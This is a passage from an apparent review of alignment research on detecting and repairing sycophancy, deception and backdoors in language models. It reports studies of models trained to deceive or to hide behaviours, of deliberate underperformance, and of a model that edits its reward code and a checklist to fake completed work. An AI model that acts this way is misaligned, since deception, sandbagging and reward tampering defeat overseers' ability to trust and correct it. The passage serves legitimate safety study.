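score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the source gains log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses the same amount. Because of the subtraction, a source gains nothing for helping to predict what the expert already expected. Every model takes a turn as source and as target. The expert can be much weaker than either because it only has to predict answers, not judge them. The researchers reason that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often also guess where others will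 go wrong, but someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting the answers of those who can.

If all the models start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. With different starting beliefs, the result still holds approximately if there are many models and experts and both groups represent the same diverse population.

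Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to undo the damage. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The same training worked less well when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

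Peer prediction also worked best when the models were much larger than the expert. Direct judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

However, honest answers were in the majority in the training experiment, because three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive. Suppose all the other models flatter the user on a false-belief prompt. The expert assigns a 66% chance that a given model will flatter, which rises to 80% after it reads a flattering answer and falls to 39% after it reads a truthful one. A flattering source then scores log(0.80 / 0.66) = 0.19, and a truthful source scores log(0.39 / 0.66) = −0.53. Training on these scores would teach the truthful model to flatter. If the expert is already certain that every model flatters, both answers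 score zero, and training on the scores would not encourage honesty.

The proof doesn't rule this out, because it considers only one model deviating from an honest group. Qiu and colleagues name collusion between models as an unsolved problem, and models that learned from similarly biased ratings can give the same flattering answers without coordinating. The proof also defines honesty as reporting one's own view, so if every model has learned the same misconception, their honest reports will repeat it and predict each other well. Similarly, *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that answers from copies of a single model can carry a different amount of information about each other than about the task.

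Adding more models helps only if some of them lack the bias, perhaps because they learned from different raters or never trained on ratings.

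## Repairing a model after flawed training

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. A developer who can't do the same has to find out what the model learned and then change it.

### Asking the model what it learned

An audit of the feedback predicts what a model will learn. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead get the trained model to describe its own habits. Models can sometimes do this when asked, but not reliably, so the researchers train an add-on that improves the answers:

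1. Take one model, here Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a different known habit. One copy downplays fire risks, and another always recommends the cheapest home.
2. Train a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own habit in answer to a general question, such as whether it does anything unusual.
3. Collect more reports from copies held back from the previous step, and have a language model grade them against the known habits. Then use DPO to train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.
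4. Attach the adapter to another model fine-tuned from the same starting point, whose habits nobody knows, and ask it the same kind of question.

This method needs no clean feedback on the new model's tasks, because the correct answers in training are descriptions of habits the developer planted and therefore already knows.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and have learned not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Its success rate was 59% with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Across repeated questions, the adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models, though a developer would have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

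Another test used a model that had learned to exploit dozens of reward-model biases and to hide that it did so. Over 100 questions, the model admitted 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. The model never said that it was trying to score well with reward models, which was the goal behind all the habits. A developer could train away all 16 and still leave that goal in place.

The adapter also produces many false alarms, because it tends to report the habits it learned to report even in models that don't have them. It described deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other problems. Its reports are therefore suggestions to check with behavioural tests. The adapter works best on habits that a model acquired after the starting model. In a test with two habits, it reported them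 22 to 26% of the time when they were new, but only 8 to 10% when the starting model already had them.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

If the habit is sycophancy, a developer can train the model on examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the correct answer. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used templates to write prompts in which a user comments on a claim known to be true or false. They chose the user's opinion at random, and the target answer always matched the truth. They kept only claims that the model judged correctly when no opinion was present. Fine-tuning on these examples also reduced sycophancy on prompts that didn't follow the templates.

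That method needs correct answers, though only to simple questions. Consistency training replaces them with the model's own answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and record its answer.
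2. Add an opinion to the same question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the longer prompt.

If the recorded answer is y, training minimizes −log P(y | question with opinion). The developer needs to know an invariance (a change to the prompt that should leave the answer the same), but doesn't need to know whether y is right.

Activation consistency training (ACT) applies the same idea to the model's internal numbers, h:

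loss = average of ‖h(question with opinion) − h₀(question alone)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before this training, and the average covers every layer and the words shared at the end of both prompts. Irpan and colleagues first tested this idea by copying the internal numbers from the plain question into the model's run on the question with the opinion. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86% without any training.

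The table shows how often each model avoided choosing a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: before | After BCT | After ACT | MMLU: before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
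| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points and lost little accuracy. Gemini started out less sycophantic and improved by about 3 points at most. Using the model's own answers mattered, because fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

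### Where consistency goes wrong

The method depends on the plain answer being good. If a model already flatters people who have given no opinion, consistency training teaches it to flatter everyone else too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by giving models bad habits and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to their own starting models, which were often sycophantic on the plain prompts too.

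The same training reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Africa and Mani think this is because the hacks varied a lot from one answer to the next, while nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of validation and praise. On this account, consistency training weakens erratic behaviors and strengthens consistent ones, which probably include behaviors that raters have rewarded for years. Earlier training also mattered. Across methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in models built on a base version of Llama but hardly changed in those built on the instruction-tuned version.

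Models trained with inoculation prompts are better candidates, because they behave well on ordinary prompts. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* tested three such models, trained on harmful advice about extreme sports. Restoring the inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers, depending on the model. One round of BCT reduced this to nearly zero.

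Users are sometimes right, and a model that ignores all opinions can't benefit from the correct ones, even when the plain answers are good. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. One newer method matches attention patterns inside the model. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

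The researchers took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a hint that named either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones. When Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction from a reward model, the removal had a similar side effect.

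In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to set the training targets, so that the model would learn to accept correct hints. On Gemma, correct hints still lost as much influence as wrong ones, and the training had a weaker effect overall. They point to another study that had more success with reinforcement learning, using hints that were correct half the time and rewarding the model for correct answers. That method requires clean feedback, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

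### Removing the influence of bad data

Sometimes a developer discovers that part of the training data was wrong. If they could find all of it, they could retrain without it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the developer finds only some of the bad examples. The aim is to correct the model's behaviour on everything the bad data affected, without damaging its other behaviour.

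The researchers tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of bad data. In the first, they added a few white pixels to the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave those images the same wrong label. This creates a backdoor, because the trained model gives that label to any image with those pixels. In the second, they swapped the labels on half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which more closely resembles a bias among raters.

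Retraining without the identified images had no effect on the backdoor until the developer had identified at least 80% of the marked ones. Below that, enough marked images remained for the model to learn the backdoor again. With the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the developer identified more of the mislabeled images. Most of the faster methods, which adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, also worked only when the developer had identified most of the bad data.

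The exception was selective synaptic dampening, which finds the weights that matter far more for the identified bad examples than for the rest of the data and shrinks them. It removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the marked images, but it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. It did not correct the confusion caused by the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between classes was spread across many. Sycophancy learned from a large preference dataset is probably also spread across many weights, so dampening a few seems unlikely to remove it.

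A method that pushes the model away from its original outputs on the bad examples also did well in a test on medical scans. The scans had only two possible labels, so moving away from the wrong one meant moving towards the right one. Preference comparisons also have two labels, so something similar might work for them, but these experiments covered only images. The results also depend on the assumption that the identified examples are a random sample of the bad ones, which would be false if, for example, a reviewer noticed only crude flattery and missed the subtle kind.

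Later methods improved on parts of this. *Potion* (2024) reports a new best result on Goel and colleagues' backdoor test, partly by choosing more carefully how strongly to unlearn. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from the model's behaviour instead of the data. It uses as little as one test example on which the model misbehaves to estimate which training examples were responsible, and the developer then retrains without them. This removed several kinds of deliberate poisoning. With a shared bias, though, the responsible examples could make up much of the dataset and include many with correct labels.

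### Automated repair of ten failures

Choosing among these repairs takes many experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave this work to AI agents, much as Anthropic had done with the weak-to-strong problem. It covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and overconfidence, each in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training and could not use answers from a stronger model.

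Three to five sets of benchmark questions measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 70%, for example, closes a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve.

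For sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap. The researchers steered the model's internal numbers away from flattery to make a less sycophantic version, then trained the original model to match that version's predictions. When they allowed only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the best result was 6.0%. This suggests that templated examples alone have a limited effect, at least on a small model.

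The repairs also worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimized for. For all ten failures, the top method improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing also helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, an AI auditor tried to provoke each failure in conversation, and an AI judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

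These gains came with losses, mainly in the models' ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Accuracy on grade-school maths also fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking repair. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities. But with only 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count, so a method that passed could still have caused a substantial loss, though not a collapse.

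When agents worked on ten failures at once in two larger models, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring methods because they made the models refuse too many harmless requests. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The repair took about 60 hours and used only about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, but the agent had used the same audit to choose the repair.

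Like the weak-to-strong agents, these agents needed a clean measure to choose among their roughly 1,600 methods, and public benchmarks provided it in the main experiments. A narrow measure isn't enough. When agents optimized a single benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has no measure to optimize when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

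### Cause or symptom

A repair can improve results on every available test and still leave the source of the behaviour in place. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, for example, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with political flattery and ending with editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a new task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000.

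When the researchers trained the model to stop gaming the earlier tasks, including the flattery, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. The drop suggests that the flattery and the tampering had something in common, which correcting the flattery did not fully remove. But tampering was already rare, and the tasks made cheating unusually easy. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern after more realistic training. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

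Gupta and colleagues looked inside the model for the cause of the errors that remained after consistency training. Earlier work had found that a user's hint reaches the answer through a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Resetting those heads to the values they had without the hint corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, about the same share as in the original model. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had evidently reduced this pathway's influence on the answer without removing the pathway.

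It also did so mainly when the hint came before the question, as all the training hints had. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the errors that wrong hints caused. Training BCT with hints in several positions helped with hints at the end, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect on hints at the start.

If the pathway is still there, later training could bring the habit back. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired models for another 125 steps on harmless instructions, and all of them became more likely to follow wrong hints. On Gemma, the four methods lost between 19 and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the unrepaired model more suggestible, by enough to explain the loss on Gemma. On Llama, ACT seemed to lose somewhat more than this effect would explain, but the difference could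 be due to chance.
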